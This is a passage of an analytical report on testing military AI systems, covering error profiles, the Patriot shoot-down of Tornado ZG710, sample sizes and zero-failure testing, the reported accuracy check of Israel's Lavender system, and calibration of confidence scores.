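Stadelmann argues that trained models will make different mistakes from people because they find statistical patterns and don't reason about causes. In one example, a language model was told that a surgeon was a boy's father and then asked how the surgeon was related to the boy. It replied that the surgeon was his mother. Its training text contained many versions of a well-known riddle with that answer, and the model gave the same answer because the question resembled the riddle, even though the question said the surgeon was the father.

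The image experiments partly support this thesis. They show that people and networks often err on different pictures, but kappa doesn't measure whether the mistakes differ in kind. One exception to the thesis is that a model can learn its labellers' mistakes, such as taking a grain store for an ammunition bunker. Even the error on the riddle is less alien than it looks, since a person who knew the original and read too quickly might give the same answer.

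If the software's errors do differ from human errors, this could help or hinder a military staff. Analysts can catch mistakes they would never make themselves, but they will find it harder to predict where the software is likely to go wrong, because their own sense of which cases are difficult is a poor guide.

### Whether users can predict the errors

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) studied this problem through what they call the error boundary, the line between the cases a system gets right and those it gets wrong. They describe the boundary by two properties.

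Error patterns differ in parsimony and stochasticity. A pattern is more parsimonious when a shorter rule describes the errors. "Wrong about vehicles under trees at dusk" is a short rule, while "wrong about vehicles under trees at dusk, or about white vehicles on sand" is longer and harder to remember. Stochasticity is how loosely the errors follow the rule. If the system is wrong whenever the rule applies and right whenever it doesn't, there is no stochasticity.

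An evaluator can search the test results for the short rule that best separates right from wrong outputs, using only features that the user can see, such as time of day or tree cover. Suppose, for illustration, that two systems are each wrong on 100 of 1,000 vehicles. For the first system, the best two-condition rule covers 110 vehicles, and the system was wrong on 85 of them. Its error rate is 77% where the rule applies and 1.7% elsewhere, so a user who checked those 110 outputs would find most of the errors. For the second system, the best two-condition rule also covers 110 vehicles, but only 20 of those outputs were wrong. The error rates are 18% and 9%, so the same amount of checking would find only a fifth of the errors. The evaluator should then test the rule on fresh cases, because a search through enough rules will find one that fits by chance.

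Bansal and colleagues tested whether such differences affect people. They paid online workers to judge whether objects on a simulated assembly line were defective, with advice from an AI called Marvin. Workers earned 4 cents for accepting good advice, lost 16 cents for accepting bad advice, and earned nothing for working out the answer without Marvin. They had no way to learn the task itself, so they could earn money only by learning when Marvin was wrong.

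Workers scored higher when one rule described Marvin's errors than when two did, and generally lower when each object had more visible features. An extra condition within a single rule helped them because it narrowed the cases on which Marvin erred. When Marvin erred only where the rule applied, the share of workers who made the best choice rose over the rounds. When it erred on 85% of cases where the rule applied and 15% of other cases, that share stayed close to half.

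That last result may overstate the difficulty. When Marvin was wrong 15% of the time outside the rule, accepting its advice there earned an average of 1 cent, compared with 4 cents when it was never wrong, so workers had less reason to accept it regardless of what they had learned. More broadly, *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) notes that little research has compared different patterns of AI error.

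Still, Bansal and colleagues sensibly advise that a buyer should sometimes prefer a slightly less accurate system whose errors are easier to learn. Another option is to tell users the rule that the errors follow. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) describes a study in which researchers planted a fault in a game-playing AI, and players who understood the fault moved their units so that they never triggered it.

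### Whether users can detect an error when it happens

A user may know that a system is less reliable at dusk and still be unable to tell whether a particular label is wrong. To detect the error, they need other evidence, such as a second sensor or a call to a neighbouring unit, and enough time to use it. Absurd errors are easier to catch than plausible ones. False alarms are usually easier to catch than misses because they appear on the screen, where someone can question them. If the software misses a slow change in enemy activity, the user has no alert to check.

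### The Patriot missile and Tornado ZG710

Early in the 2003 Iraq war, a US Patriot missile battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet, ZG710, as it returned to base, killing both crew members. The main public account is the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the Royal Air Force inquiry. Patriot's software classified objects using rules written by people rather than learned from data, but the error profile works just as well for such a system.

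The battery's crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on their screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, was heading straight for them. They sent an electronic "friend or foe" query, which a friendly aircraft should answer automatically. They fired after receiving no answer.

| Dimension | Tornado ZG710 |
|---|---|
| Direction | False alarm |
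| Confusion | Friendly jet taken for an anti-radiation missile |
| Size | Identity completely wrong, position accurate enough for the interceptor to hit |
| Consequence | Two deaths, with no way to reverse the decision after launch |
| Pattern | Systematic for aircraft with a similar flight profile and no "friend" reply, but rare overall |
| Cause | Several faults in software, equipment, training and planning |
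| Predictability | Partly foreseeable by specialists, but the crew had little training in false alarms |
| Detection | Very difficult in about a minute without a wider view of the airspace |

The programmed criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide. The inquiry thought they should have been much tighter and fitted to the missiles Iraq had. The Tornado met the criteria as it began its descent. Its transponder, the device that answers the query, also had a fault, most likely a loss of power that the cockpit did not display. An encrypted reply would have prevented the misclassification. The battery could have used a second, unencrypted type of query, but nobody had loaded the codes. Much of its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and had a poor picture of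 other aircraft nearby.

Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* suggests that automation and its speed were probably enough on their own to cause the shoot-down. That is hard to reconcile with the inquiry's finding about the encrypted reply. Ivor Caplin (2004), then a junior defence minister, told Parliament that the shoot-down had no single cause.

The rate of such errors depends on whether they are counted per flight or per engagement. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, counted 41,000 coalition flights in the war and two cases in which Patriots fired on friendly aircraft, or about one for every 20,000 flights. Patriots engaged only nine ballistic missiles in the same period, so two of their eleven engagements, or 18%, were against friendly aircraft. A crew deciding whether to fire needed to know the second rate,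 which was far higher than the first because there were so many friendly flights.

The error also followed a simple pattern, occurring when an aircraft had a certain flight profile and did not reply to the query. A real missile would have met the same two conditions, so the crew could not use them to recognise the error, even though such a simple pattern should have been easy to learn. Nor could the crew see whether a missing reply meant an enemy or a broken transponder. Specialists had more warning, because the encrypted system had performed poorly in many training exercises. The Ministry of Defence records that crews learned to react quickly and trust the system, and that their training did not focus on identifying false alarms.

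The inquiry found that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. A real anti-radiation missile could have hit them in the meantime, but the finding shows that detecting an error can depend as much on the time available as on what is on the screen. In the other fatal case, involving a US Navy F/A-18, the operator had information he could have checked. Brookings cites a 2019 study that found he approved the recommendation to fire without independently examining it.

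### The claim that AI systems do not fail

In his Just Security article, Holland Michel objects to calling any of this machine error, arguing that AI systems "do not fail". Unless a computer has been hacked or has malfunctioned, he says, it does exactly what its algorithms and code dictate. If software labels a child with a stick as an adult with a gun and soldiers kill the child, he places the fault with the humans. His reason is partly legal. Militaries accept that a machine cannot be responsible under the laws of war, so he concludes that it can't break those laws by being wrong.

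By Holland Michel's account, Patriot's software did not fail when it identified a friendly jet as an incoming missile. Engineers define failure more broadly. To them, a product fails when it doesn't perform its required function, whether because a part broke or because the design was unsuitable. They therefore check separately whether software follows its design and whether the design meets the need. The Tornado inquiry reported no malfunction in Patriot's classification software but listed the programmed criteria among the causes of the accident. The Defense Science Board likewise called the software, displays and operating rules a poor match for the conditions of the war.

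His claim fits trained models even less well. Nobody wrote a rule that sticks are guns, and the developers wanted the opposite result. Stadelmann takes a similar position, suggesting that the model that ranked the civilian supply site as hostile may not have been wrong "in a technical sense", because it correctly recognised a familiar pattern. Whether the output was wrong depends on how the task was stated. A commander would almost certainly have asked for sites that enemy forces use now, and by that standard it was wrong.

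Holland Michel's article refers to the AI's "misidentification" of the child, so he too needs a way to say that an output was wrong. His legal point holds without the stronger claim. An evaluator can record a false alarm as an error by the software while investigators ask who chose the criteria, who sent the battery out without its communications equipment, and who trained the crew to trust what they saw.

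## Estimating error rates from limited tests

After identifying the kinds of mistake a system makes, an evaluator estimates how often each kind occurs. The estimate nearly always comes from a sample, because nobody can establish the truth about every vehicle in a district.

### Choosing the sample

The sample should come from the cases that the task statement covers, and every such case should have a known chance of selection. People tend to keep clear footage, so a sample of whatever is at hand, though easier to collect, will probably contain too much of it. A test on 5,000 clear clips gives a very precise estimate of how the system performs on clear clips, but not of how it performs across all the cases in the task statement.

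Random sampling works poorly when targets are rare. If 1% of objects are targets, a random sample of 300 will contain about three, which is far too few to estimate recall. The evaluator can instead sample targets and other objects separately, taking perhaps 300 of each, and add extra ambulances or other types for which a mistake would be especially serious. The evaluator must then reweight the results to match the mix of objects that will be present on a mission.

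The errors a test can measure also depend on whether the sample comes from the system's alarms or from everything it examined. Checking 300 alarms measures precision but not the miss rate, because missed targets don't raise alarms.

### How rare targets produce mostly false alarms

Suppose a district contains 10,000 objects, of which 100 are targets. A system detects 90% of the targets and wrongly flags 5% of the other objects.

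- True alarms: 90% of 100 = 90
- False alarms: 5% of 9,900 = 495
- Share of alarms that are right: 90 / (90 + 495) = 15.4%

More than five alarms in six are wrong, even though the system detects 90% of targets and falsely flags only 5% of other objects. Those other objects outnumber the targets by 99 to 1, so false alarms outnumber correct ones. Detecting every target would raise the share of correct alarms only to 16.8%. To make nine alarms in ten correct, the developers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 0.1%.

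A test with 100 targets and 100 other objects would not reveal the problem, because the same system would give 90 true alarms and 5 false ones. A supplier could then truthfully report that 95% of its alarms were right.

### The margin of error

A system with a true error rate of 10% won't make exactly 30 errors in every 300 cases. For a sample of n independent cases in which a share p of the outputs is right, the usual approximate 95% margin is:

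margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

If a system gets 90% of 300 test cases right, the margin of error at 95% confidence is 3.4 percentage points, so the interval runs from 86.6% to 93.4%. The 95% means that if testers drew many samples and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true accuracy. Halving the margin takes four times as many cases, or 1,200 in this example.

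A modest uncertainty in the false-alarm rate can make the share of alarms that are correct in the field much more uncertain. If the 5% in the district example came from 10 false alarms among 200 objects, an exact calculation gives a range of 2.4% to 9% for the true rate. The share of correct alarms in the district could then be anywhere from 9% to 27%, even if we knew the detection rate exactly.

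The simple formula works badly when there are few errors. When there are none, it gives a margin of error of zero, which wrongly implies that even a handful of correct answers is enough to prove the system perfect.

### What a test without errors permits one to claim

Mechanical and electrical engineers have long dealt with this case through zero-failure testing. The tester asks how likely a bad system would be to pass. If the true error rate is 1%, each trial has a 99% chance of success, and the chance of n successes in a row is 0.99ⁿ. To claim a rate below 1% with 95% confidence, the tester needs enough trials to bring that chance down to 5%:

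0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 = 298.1

The tester therefore needs 299 trials without an error. A system with a higher error rate would be even less likely to pass them all. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) gives a 95% upper limit on the error rate of about 3/n after n trials without an error.

A single error raises the number of trials needed to support the same claim from 299 to 473. *CORE-RL* (2026), which covers the testing of software that learns by trial and error, gives figures for a looser claim, a failure rate below 5% with 90% confidence. That claim requires 45 trials with no failures, 77 with one, 105 with two and 132 with three.

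The tester has to set the test plan before the trials begin. Suppose an error appears on trial 250, the developers patch the software, and the tester runs another 50 trials without an error. The tester can't add the earlier 249 successes to these 50, because the earlier trials tested a different version.

### Why repeated scenes are not independent trials

*Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) notes that the binomial model behind this calculation assumes every trial has the same chance of error. The calculation also assumes that errors are independent, but errors on footage from a military exercise usually are not. For example, a system might make no errors on 300 clips, 30 of each of ten vehicles. If it always gets all the clips of a vehicle right or all of them wrong, the tester has only ten trials, and the upper limit on the error rate is 26%, compared with 1% for 300 independent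 trials.

Most tests fall somewhere in between. Survey statisticians divide the number of cases by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of cases in each group and ρ (rho) is the correlation between results in the same group. With 30 clips per vehicle and a correlation of 0.2, the 300 clips are worth about 44 independent ones, which gives an upper limit of roughly 6.6% on the error rate. The correlation can't be estimated from a test without errors, so the tester has to take it from earlier tests or assume a cautious value. When errors do occur, their order can help. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) analyses road tests of self-driving vehicles differently depending on whether any failures came one after another.

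Even the ten vehicles were all filmed on the same training ground, in the same week's weather, and parked by crews with their own habits. Another thousand clips from that week would still cover only one exercise. Filming 100 vehicles three times each, across several exercises, would give the evaluator far more information than filming ten vehicles 30 times each.

The same problem can arise outside imagery. *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026) tested language models that turn written requirements into a formal engineering notation. It found no failures in 604 cases and calculated a failure rate below about 0.5%, which it properly limits to the mixture of four models tested. But each case pairs a prompt with a model, so the 604 cases may have been the same 151 prompts given to all four models. If so, and if the models tended to fail on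 the same prompts, the upper limit could be as high as 2%. Only 51% of outputs conformed to the notation's rules at the first attempt, and the software revised the rest until they did. An output that conforms could still misstate the requirement.

### The accuracy claim for Lavender

A single accuracy figure can establish little, as the case of Lavender shows. This Israeli system scores people in Gaza on how likely they are to belong to a militant group. According to six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers cited in +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), about two weeks into the war that began in October 2023, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people the system had selected. They reportedly found it 90% accurate "in identifying an individual's affiliation with Hamas", after which the army authorised its sweeping use. The Guardian's *‘The machine did it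 coldly’* (2024) attributes the check to Unit 8200, the intelligence unit that developed Lavender, but it draws on the same testimony and so is not independent confirmation.

Neither account gives the exact sample size. If it was 300, the margin of error was about 3.4 percentage points. The officers said that Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people at its peak. If the same accuracy had held for all of them, the system would have wrongly marked about 2,400 to 5,000 people.

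The sample came from people Lavender had selected, so the 90% was its precision. It does not measure how many militants the system missed. The 10% error rate among those selected is also much higher than the false-alarm rate, which is the share of all non-militants who were wrongly selected. Ten per cent of 37,000 is 3,700 people, or about one in 600 of the non-militants among Gaza's 2.3 million residents. An official could therefore describe the same result as "wrong about one person in ten" or "wrong about one civilian in 600".

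It is unclear what counted as "accurate" in this check. +972 first says the check tested for affiliation with Hamas, but later says the other 10% were not members of its military wing. Those are different standards, because Hamas also ran Gaza's government. A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said that the term "Hamas operative" was applied loosely in the training data, which included civil defence workers. If the checkers used an equally loose definition, they would have counted some civilians as correct identifications.

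A comparison suggests that they may have done so. Ninety per cent of 37,000 is 33,300, whereas The Guardian reports pre-war estimates that Hamas's military wing had 25,000 to 30,000 members. The comparison is rough because Lavender also marked members of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group, and the estimates may be wrong.

The system's settings changed too. One officer said that they lowered the score threshold for attacks on days without enough targets, and that a broader definition of an operative brought in police officers and civil defence staff. People with lower scores resemble known militants less, so precision probably fell. A sample checked at one threshold can't be used to estimate by how much. The same officer said that most of Lavender's mistakes arose when a target had given his phone to a relative or another man. A check of intelligence files could confirm that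 the phone's recorded owner belonged to Hamas without revealing who now carried it. Nobody has said publicly whether the checkers looked for this.

Rainer Rehak, a computer scientist who has co-written a critical paper on Lavender, says in *“Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system”* that Lavender's error rate of about 10% came from one manual internal test. He also says the system learned from a few confirmed militants and many people whose status was unknown. If so, its training data contained no confirmed civilians, and developers could not have used those data to measure how often it flagged civilians.

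### The Israeli military's reply and the legal question

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) dispute the basis of these reports. In a reply to The Guardian, the IDF denied using any AI system that identifies militants or tries to predict whether someone is one. It called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack. In a longer explanation (IDF, 2024, updated in October 2026), it gave no accuracy figure but added that an analyst must assess the intelligence on each person and that inclusion in the database can't be the sole basis for targeting anyone.

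Both descriptions could be true, because they partly cover different things. The IDF sets out what its procedures require, while the officers describe what they did, which by one account was to spend 20 seconds confirming that the target was a man. The IDF's denial that any system makes predictions is harder to accept. +972 obtained footage and slides of a 2023 lecture in which the head of Unit 8200's data science centre described rating people by their resemblance to known militants and choosing a threshold. He said the military had used such a system in 2021. Still, *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, cautions that outsiders can't fully judge the reported claims unless the IDF opens its systems to them.

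Even if the 90% figure were measured perfectly, it would not show whether a particular person may lawfully be attacked. Under the IDF's own statement of the law, a lawful target must belong to an organised armed group or take a direct part in hostilities, and commanders must weigh the expected harm to civilians before each strike. Affiliation with Hamas does not establish either membership or direct participation, and the sample provided no information about expected civilian harm.

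An average error rate also conceals differences between individuals, so it can't justify an individual strike. One source told +972 that when officers did not know whether the machine was right, they knew that "statistically it's fine". But a man flagged because he shares a militant's name and nickname belongs to a group in which the error rate could be far above 10%. Ben Daniel (2026) argues more broadly, in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, that AI gave mass bombardment the appearance of thousands of legally defensible decisions.

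### Faulty labels and test data seen in training

When targets are rare, a few wrong labels can badly distort an estimate. In the earlier example, 100 of the 10,000 objects were targets. If the labellers find every real target but also mislabel 1% of the other objects as targets, the test set will list 199 targets, 99 of them false. A perfect system would report only the 100 real ones, so the tester would record a recall of about 50%.

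Evaluators should recheck every case where the system and the label disagree, along with a random sample of the cases where they agree. Rechecking only the disagreements would correct this example, but it could never lower the system's score, because it misses the cases where the system and the labellers made the same mistake.

Test scores are also misleading if the test material was in the training data. This can happen by accident when developers shuffle the frames of a video and put some in the training set and the rest in the test set. Both sets then contain images of the same lorry on the same road, taken a fraction of a second apart. If 300 of 1,000 test images are near-copies of training images, and the system gets 99% of those right but only 80% of the new ones, its score will be 85.7%. A unit that uses the system in a new area should expect accuracy closer to 80%, or less if conditions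 are harder there. Developers can avoid this problem by keeping all images of the same vehicle, place or date in the same set. For a language model trained on large amounts of web text, it is safer to write new questions or use reports dated after its training ended.

Repeated testing can leak information even if no test image enters the training set. Suppose a supplier tries 20 versions of a model on the same 300 cases and submits the best. If every version is really 90% accurate and their errors are unrelated, the best will score about 93% by luck. A buyer can guard against this by keeping a separate test set that the supplier never sees, and using it only once.

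### Errors too rare to measure directly

Under the rule of 3/n, demonstrating a low failure rate can require more tests than anyone could run. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* calculates that showing a failure rate of at most one in a billion would take about three billion runs without a failure. The same problem arises at much higher failure rates. In the 2003 Iraq war, Patriot batteries fired on friendly aircraft about once in every 20,000 coalition flights. To show with 95% confidence that a modified system had a lower rate, a tester would need about 60,000 flights without an incident, well above the 41,000 that the coalition flew during the war.

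One alternative is to prove mathematically that the software is correct for most inputs and test only the rest. If proofs cover all but a thousandth of the inputs, the three billion runs fall to three million. This could work for a program that calculates an aircraft's range, but it is much less useful for an image model, because nobody can write a complete formal definition of what a missile launcher looks like.

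Aviation builds up evidence of reliability in stages. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) observes that an aircraft type may make about 1,000 test flights before certification and then hundreds of millions in service. It argues that regulators need enough confidence only for the first six months with a small fleet, after which safe flying in those months supports confidence in the next six. The argument also relies on strong prior evidence, from how engineers built and checked the software, that it may contain no faults. Trained models rarely come with such evidence. Staging also requires that failures are noticed and that the software stays much the same. An air crash is hard to overlook, but a wrongly nominated building may go unnoticed unless someone samples the system's outputs in service. With a new model every 90 days, evaluators would also largely have to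 start gathering evidence again each time.

Evaluators can sometimes estimate the rate of a rare error by measuring how often the dangerous conditions occur and how often the system errs in them. The Patriot misclassification required a friendly aircraft with a certain flight profile and no "friend" reply. Testers could simulate hundreds of such approaches and find, say, that the software misclassifies half of them. If maintenance and flight records suggest that one flight in 10,000 produces these conditions, the estimated error rate is one in 20,000 flights. The weak point is the one-in-10,000 figure, which may be badly wrong in a new war. The method also covers only the dangerous conditions that somebody has thought to simulate.

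## Testing whether a system's stated confidence can be believed

An error rate describes a system's outputs as a group, but an officer usually judges a single output, often with a confidence score such as "tank, 90%". If the scores are dependable, the officer can act on outputs with high scores and send those with low scores to an analyst. Evaluators have to test the scores separately from the labels, because an accurate system can still produce misleading scores.

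### Where the scores come from

An image model first calculates a raw number, z, for each of the K labels it knows. A standard formula called softmax then turns the raw numbers into scores that add up to 100%:

score for label k = e^(z_k) / (e^(z_1) + e^(z_2) + … + e^(z_K))

In an invented example, raw numbers of 2 for "lorry", 1 for "missile launcher" and 0 for "bus" give scores of 67%, 24% and 9%. Doubling the raw numbers leaves "lorry" in first place but raises its score to 87%. The formula does not take into account how often the model is right, although the scores look like probabilities. They add up to 100% even for a type of vehicle that was absent from the model's training data.

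Training can push a network's confidence scores too high. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) explain in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that once a network classifies almost all its training images correctly, further training can still reduce the penalty it minimises by raising the scores on those images. The network then gives similarly high scores to new images, which it classifies correctly less often.

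Developers of a language model can read the probability it computes for each word. Users of a commercial model often cannot see these probabilities, so they ask the model to give its confidence as a percentage, which it generates as text like the rest of its reply. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the models' internal calculations contained well-calibrated information about whether an answer was right, but that the percentages they stated were almost unrelated to it.

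### Measuring calibration

A system is calibrated if about 80% of the outputs with a score of 80% are right, and the same holds for every other score:

P(output is right | score = p) = p, for every p

The evaluator groups test outputs with similar confidence scores and compares each group's average score with the share of its outputs that were correct. A reliability diagram plots the average score on the horizontal axis and the share correct on the vertical axis. Points on the diagonal show calibrated confidence, points below it show overconfidence, and points above it show underconfidence.

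Suppose, for illustration, that a system produces 1,000 outputs with only two scores.

| Confidence score | Outputs | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 600 | 420 | 70% | 20 points |
| 60% | 400 | 240 | 60% | None |
| All | 1,000 | 660 | 66% | |

Expected calibration error (ECE) averages the gaps, weighting each group b by its share of the N outputs:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |share right in b − average score in b|

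ECE = 0.6 × |0.70 − 0.90| + 0.4 × |0.60 − 0.60| = 0.12

The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, needs no groups. It takes each output's score, p, subtracts 1 if the output was right or 0 if it was wrong, squares the result and averages over all outputs:

Brier score = (1 / N) × Σ (p_i − y_i)²

A lower Brier score is better. An output with a stated confidence of 90% adds 0.01 to the sum if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong, so confident mistakes raise the score most. The Brier score for the whole example is 0.246. If the system had attached its overall accuracy of 66% to every output, the Brier score would have been 0.224, so a user would have been slightly better off without the individual confidence figures.

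A lower Brier score is better, and the expected score is lowest when each stated confidence equals the true chance of being right, so a supplier can't improve it by inflating confidence. Some researchers sum the squared errors over every label, which gives a range of 0 to 2 rather than 0 to 1, so a buyer should check that two suppliers used the same formula before comparing their figures.

### What a low calibration error can conceal

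Attaching a confidence of 66% to every output would also reduce the ECE to zero. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that such scores are perfectly calibrated on average but are the same for right and wrong answers. They would be useless to an officer deciding which outputs to check.

Averages can also hide differences between types of target. Suppose the 600 outputs with a score of 90% cover 300 armoured vehicles, of which the system labelled 285 correctly, and 300 pick-up trucks, of which it labelled 135 correctly. Its accuracy is 70% overall, as in the table, but 95% for armoured vehicles and 45% for pick-up trucks. The evaluator should therefore draw a separate reliability diagram for each type of target that matters.

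Small tests create a different problem, because some of the gap in each group is due to chance. If an evaluator divides 300 outputs into ten groups of 30, with confidence scores between 70% and 90%, even a perfectly calibrated system will show an ECE of nearly 0.06 on average. The result also depends on where the evaluator draws the boundaries between groups, so the report should give the number of outputs in each group alongside the ECE.

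### Answering fewer cases to make fewer errors

Many systems let users set a confidence cut-off and refer everything below it to a person. The share of cases the system still answers is its coverage. In the example, acting on all 1,000 outputs gives an error rate of 34%. Acting only on the 600 with a score of 90% cuts coverage to 60%, but lowers the error rate only to 30%. The cut-off stops users acting on 160 wrong outputs, but it also sends analysts 240 outputs that were right.

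A system with the same overall accuracy could make far fewer errors among its high-scoring outputs. If 570 of its 600 high-scoring outputs were right and only 90 of the other 400 were, it would still get 660 right, but its error rate at 60% coverage would be 5%. Evaluators should therefore plot the error rate at every level of coverage. They also need to know how many cases the unit's analysts can examine, since a cut-off that refers 400 vehicles an hour won't work if the team can examine only 50.

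Correcting the scores would not improve this trade-off. If the developers relabelled the 90% group as 70%, the ECE would fall to zero, but the same 600 outputs would have the highest scores and 30% of them would still be wrong.

Correct scores help a user decide whether to act on an output. Suppose acting on a wrong output is four times as bad as setting aside a right one. The officer should then act only when the chance of being right is above 80%. The 600 outputs marked 90% seem to qualify, but 180 of them are wrong. If setting aside a right output counts as 1 unit of harm, acting on all 600 does 720 units of harm, while setting them all aside does 420. If the system had shown the correct score of 70%, the officer would have set them aside.

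Hensoldt and Fraunhofer IOSB's *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025) illustrates abstention with a naval example. A classifier with 20 ship types processes a photograph of a whaling boat and assigns 28% to "training ship", a largely civilian type, and 20% to "patrol boat", a military type. In the imagined scenario, the software warns a submarine officer that its classification is inconclusive, and the officer zooms in and recognises a harpoon.

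The software should refer such a case, but comparing only two types is incomplete. The other 18 types share the remaining 52%, so the chance that the ship is military depends on the sum of the scores for all the military types. The white paper also suggests that the low scores show the system can detect its own uncertainty about an unfamiliar boat. One specially chosen photograph from a defence manufacturer and its research partner is weak evidence for that. An evaluator would need to show the classifier many unfamiliar ships and count how many received high scores.

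### Stated confidence in current language models

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, asked 15 commercial language models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions and had them state a confidence with each answer. Some questions had answers that a model could work out, while others were almost impossible to know, such as the colour of a kiosk in Madrid on a given date. Someone who guessed at random among the four choices and always stated 25% would have a Brier score of 0.1875. Five of the 15 models did worse than that, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was last with 0.367. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, both with 0.103, and a human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question scored 0.105.

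The researchers conclude that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was not the best calibrated. Their evidence is thin, because it tied with Claude to three decimal places and the Brier score rewards accuracy as well as calibration. The poor results of the weakest models are more useful to a buyer, because one of them, Flash-Lite, was among Google's most recent models and shares a name and version number with one of the best. Small models that a unit might run on its own computers need particular care. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites earlier tests in which such models gave near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they were right.

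A model that interprets pictures as well as text may misread the image, or read it correctly but reason badly. Xiao, Xu and Gan (2026), in *VL-Calibration*, note that a single confidence score mixes these two kinds of error. They trained models to give separate scores for reading the image and for reasoning, and report better calibration on 13 benchmarks. However, *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) examined models trained this way and found that hiding a model's own reasoning from it raised its confidence on most of the ten benchmarks. A score that depended on the reasoning should normally have fallen. A low calibration error therefore does not prove that the confidence reflects what the model found in the picture.

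None of these tests used intelligence reports or drone video. An intelligence summary may contain a dozen claims, and a reader given a single percentage for the whole summary can't tell which of them to check.

### The Air Force test of 2021

The best-known military case of misplaced confidence is an experimental target-recognition program described by Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior US Air Force intelligence official. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* (December 2021), the program first had to find one surface-to-surface missile using data from a sensor that viewed the scene at a slant. It then had to find several missiles using data from a different sensor that viewed them from almost directly above. Simpson said that the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time" but was "confident that it was right 90 percent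 of the time". He blamed the training data.

If the 90% was the program's average score, its ECE was at least 0.65, and its wrong outputs must also have had high scores. Even if every correct output had scored 100%, the wrong three-quarters would need to average about 87% for the overall average to reach 90%. A rule that referred low-scoring outputs to an analyst would probably have caught few of the mistakes.

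Defense One doesn't name the program or give the number of images, the accuracy with the original sensor, or the split between misses and false alarms. It also doesn't explain how the 90% was calculated, which might mean that the program was highly confident in nine cases out of ten. No official report of the test appears to be public. Because the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles changed together, outsiders can't tell which of them caused the poor performance.

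Later accounts of the test have added details but no evidence. HotHardware's *US Air Force Finds AI Brittle And Not Great At Tactical Targeting* calls the 90% a "confidence interval", which is different from a stated confidence, and changes the type of missile to surface-to-air. Military Times says the test took place in "real conditions", a phrase that Defense One does not use.

Simpson's main point still holds despite these gaps if the 90% was an average score. Even if the test had contained only 20 images and the system had labelled five correctly, its true accuracy could have been anywhere from 9% to 49%, still far below 90%. But this is one test that an official chose to mention, so it can't be used to estimate how often military systems are this overconfident.

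It also shows the danger of using scores to estimate accuracy in the field, where reference truth is scarce. Averaging the scores would have given an estimate of 90%. A more careful method uses labelled data to pick a cut-off so that the share of outputs scoring above it matches the known accuracy, then takes the share of new outputs above that cut-off as the accuracy estimate. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) warns that both methods assume scores relate to errors as they did in the labelled data, which is hard to guarantee when a radar's surroundings change.

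### Recalibration

Recalibration adjusts the scores after training. The evaluator or developer sets aside labelled cases, measures how far the scores are from the share of answers that are correct, and fits a correction. The simplest common method, temperature scaling, divides all the raw numbers by a single value, T, before applying the softmax formula. In the lorry example, a T of 2 would undo the doubling of the raw numbers and return the score from 87% to 67%. Dividing by T doesn't change which label scores highest, so accuracy stays the same.

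Temperature scaling can work very well on familiar data. Guo and colleagues used it to cut the ECE of one large image network from 16.5% to 1.3%. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found that three newer types of vision model tended to be underconfident on familiar photographs. Temperature scaling reduced the ECE of one of them, ConvNeXt, from 9.4% to 1.6%.

The method assumes that the labelled cases and the cases in use come from the same source. When Hekler and colleagues distorted the photographs severely, recalibration made the newer model EVA worse, adding 0.034 to its ECE at the highest level of distortion. Poor images usually lower a model's accuracy faster than they lower its scores, which pushes it towards overconfidence. The newer models' scores were too low to begin with, which offset some of this effect, but recalibration on clear photographs removed that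 offset.

Satellite images gave worse results. *Beyond Accuracy: Assessing Calibration of Geospatial Foundation Models* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 image models, each with a small classifier trained on top. On clear images they averaged 84% accuracy with an ECE below 0.04. Moderate artificial cloud cut accuracy to 34%, and the heaviest to 15%. For the models first trained on satellite and aerial images, the ECE under moderate cloud was 0.400 before temperature scaling and 0.403 after.

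Abstention failed along with recalibration, because many of the wrong answers had high scores. As the cloud thickened, the benefit of setting aside the least confident 10% of outputs fell to zero. A buyer also could not choose the safest model from its results on clear images, since the models' calibration ranking under cloud was almost unrelated to their ranking without it. The clouds were artificial and the researchers did not retrain the underlying models, so a fully trained military system might do better. The researchers also checked 152 papers that introduced models of this kind, and none reported a measure of calibration, so buyers will often have to measure it themselves.

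These two studies disagree about whether modern vision models start out overconfident, and Hekler and colleagues found that the pattern changed again with medical images. An evaluator therefore can't infer a system's calibration from the type of model it uses.

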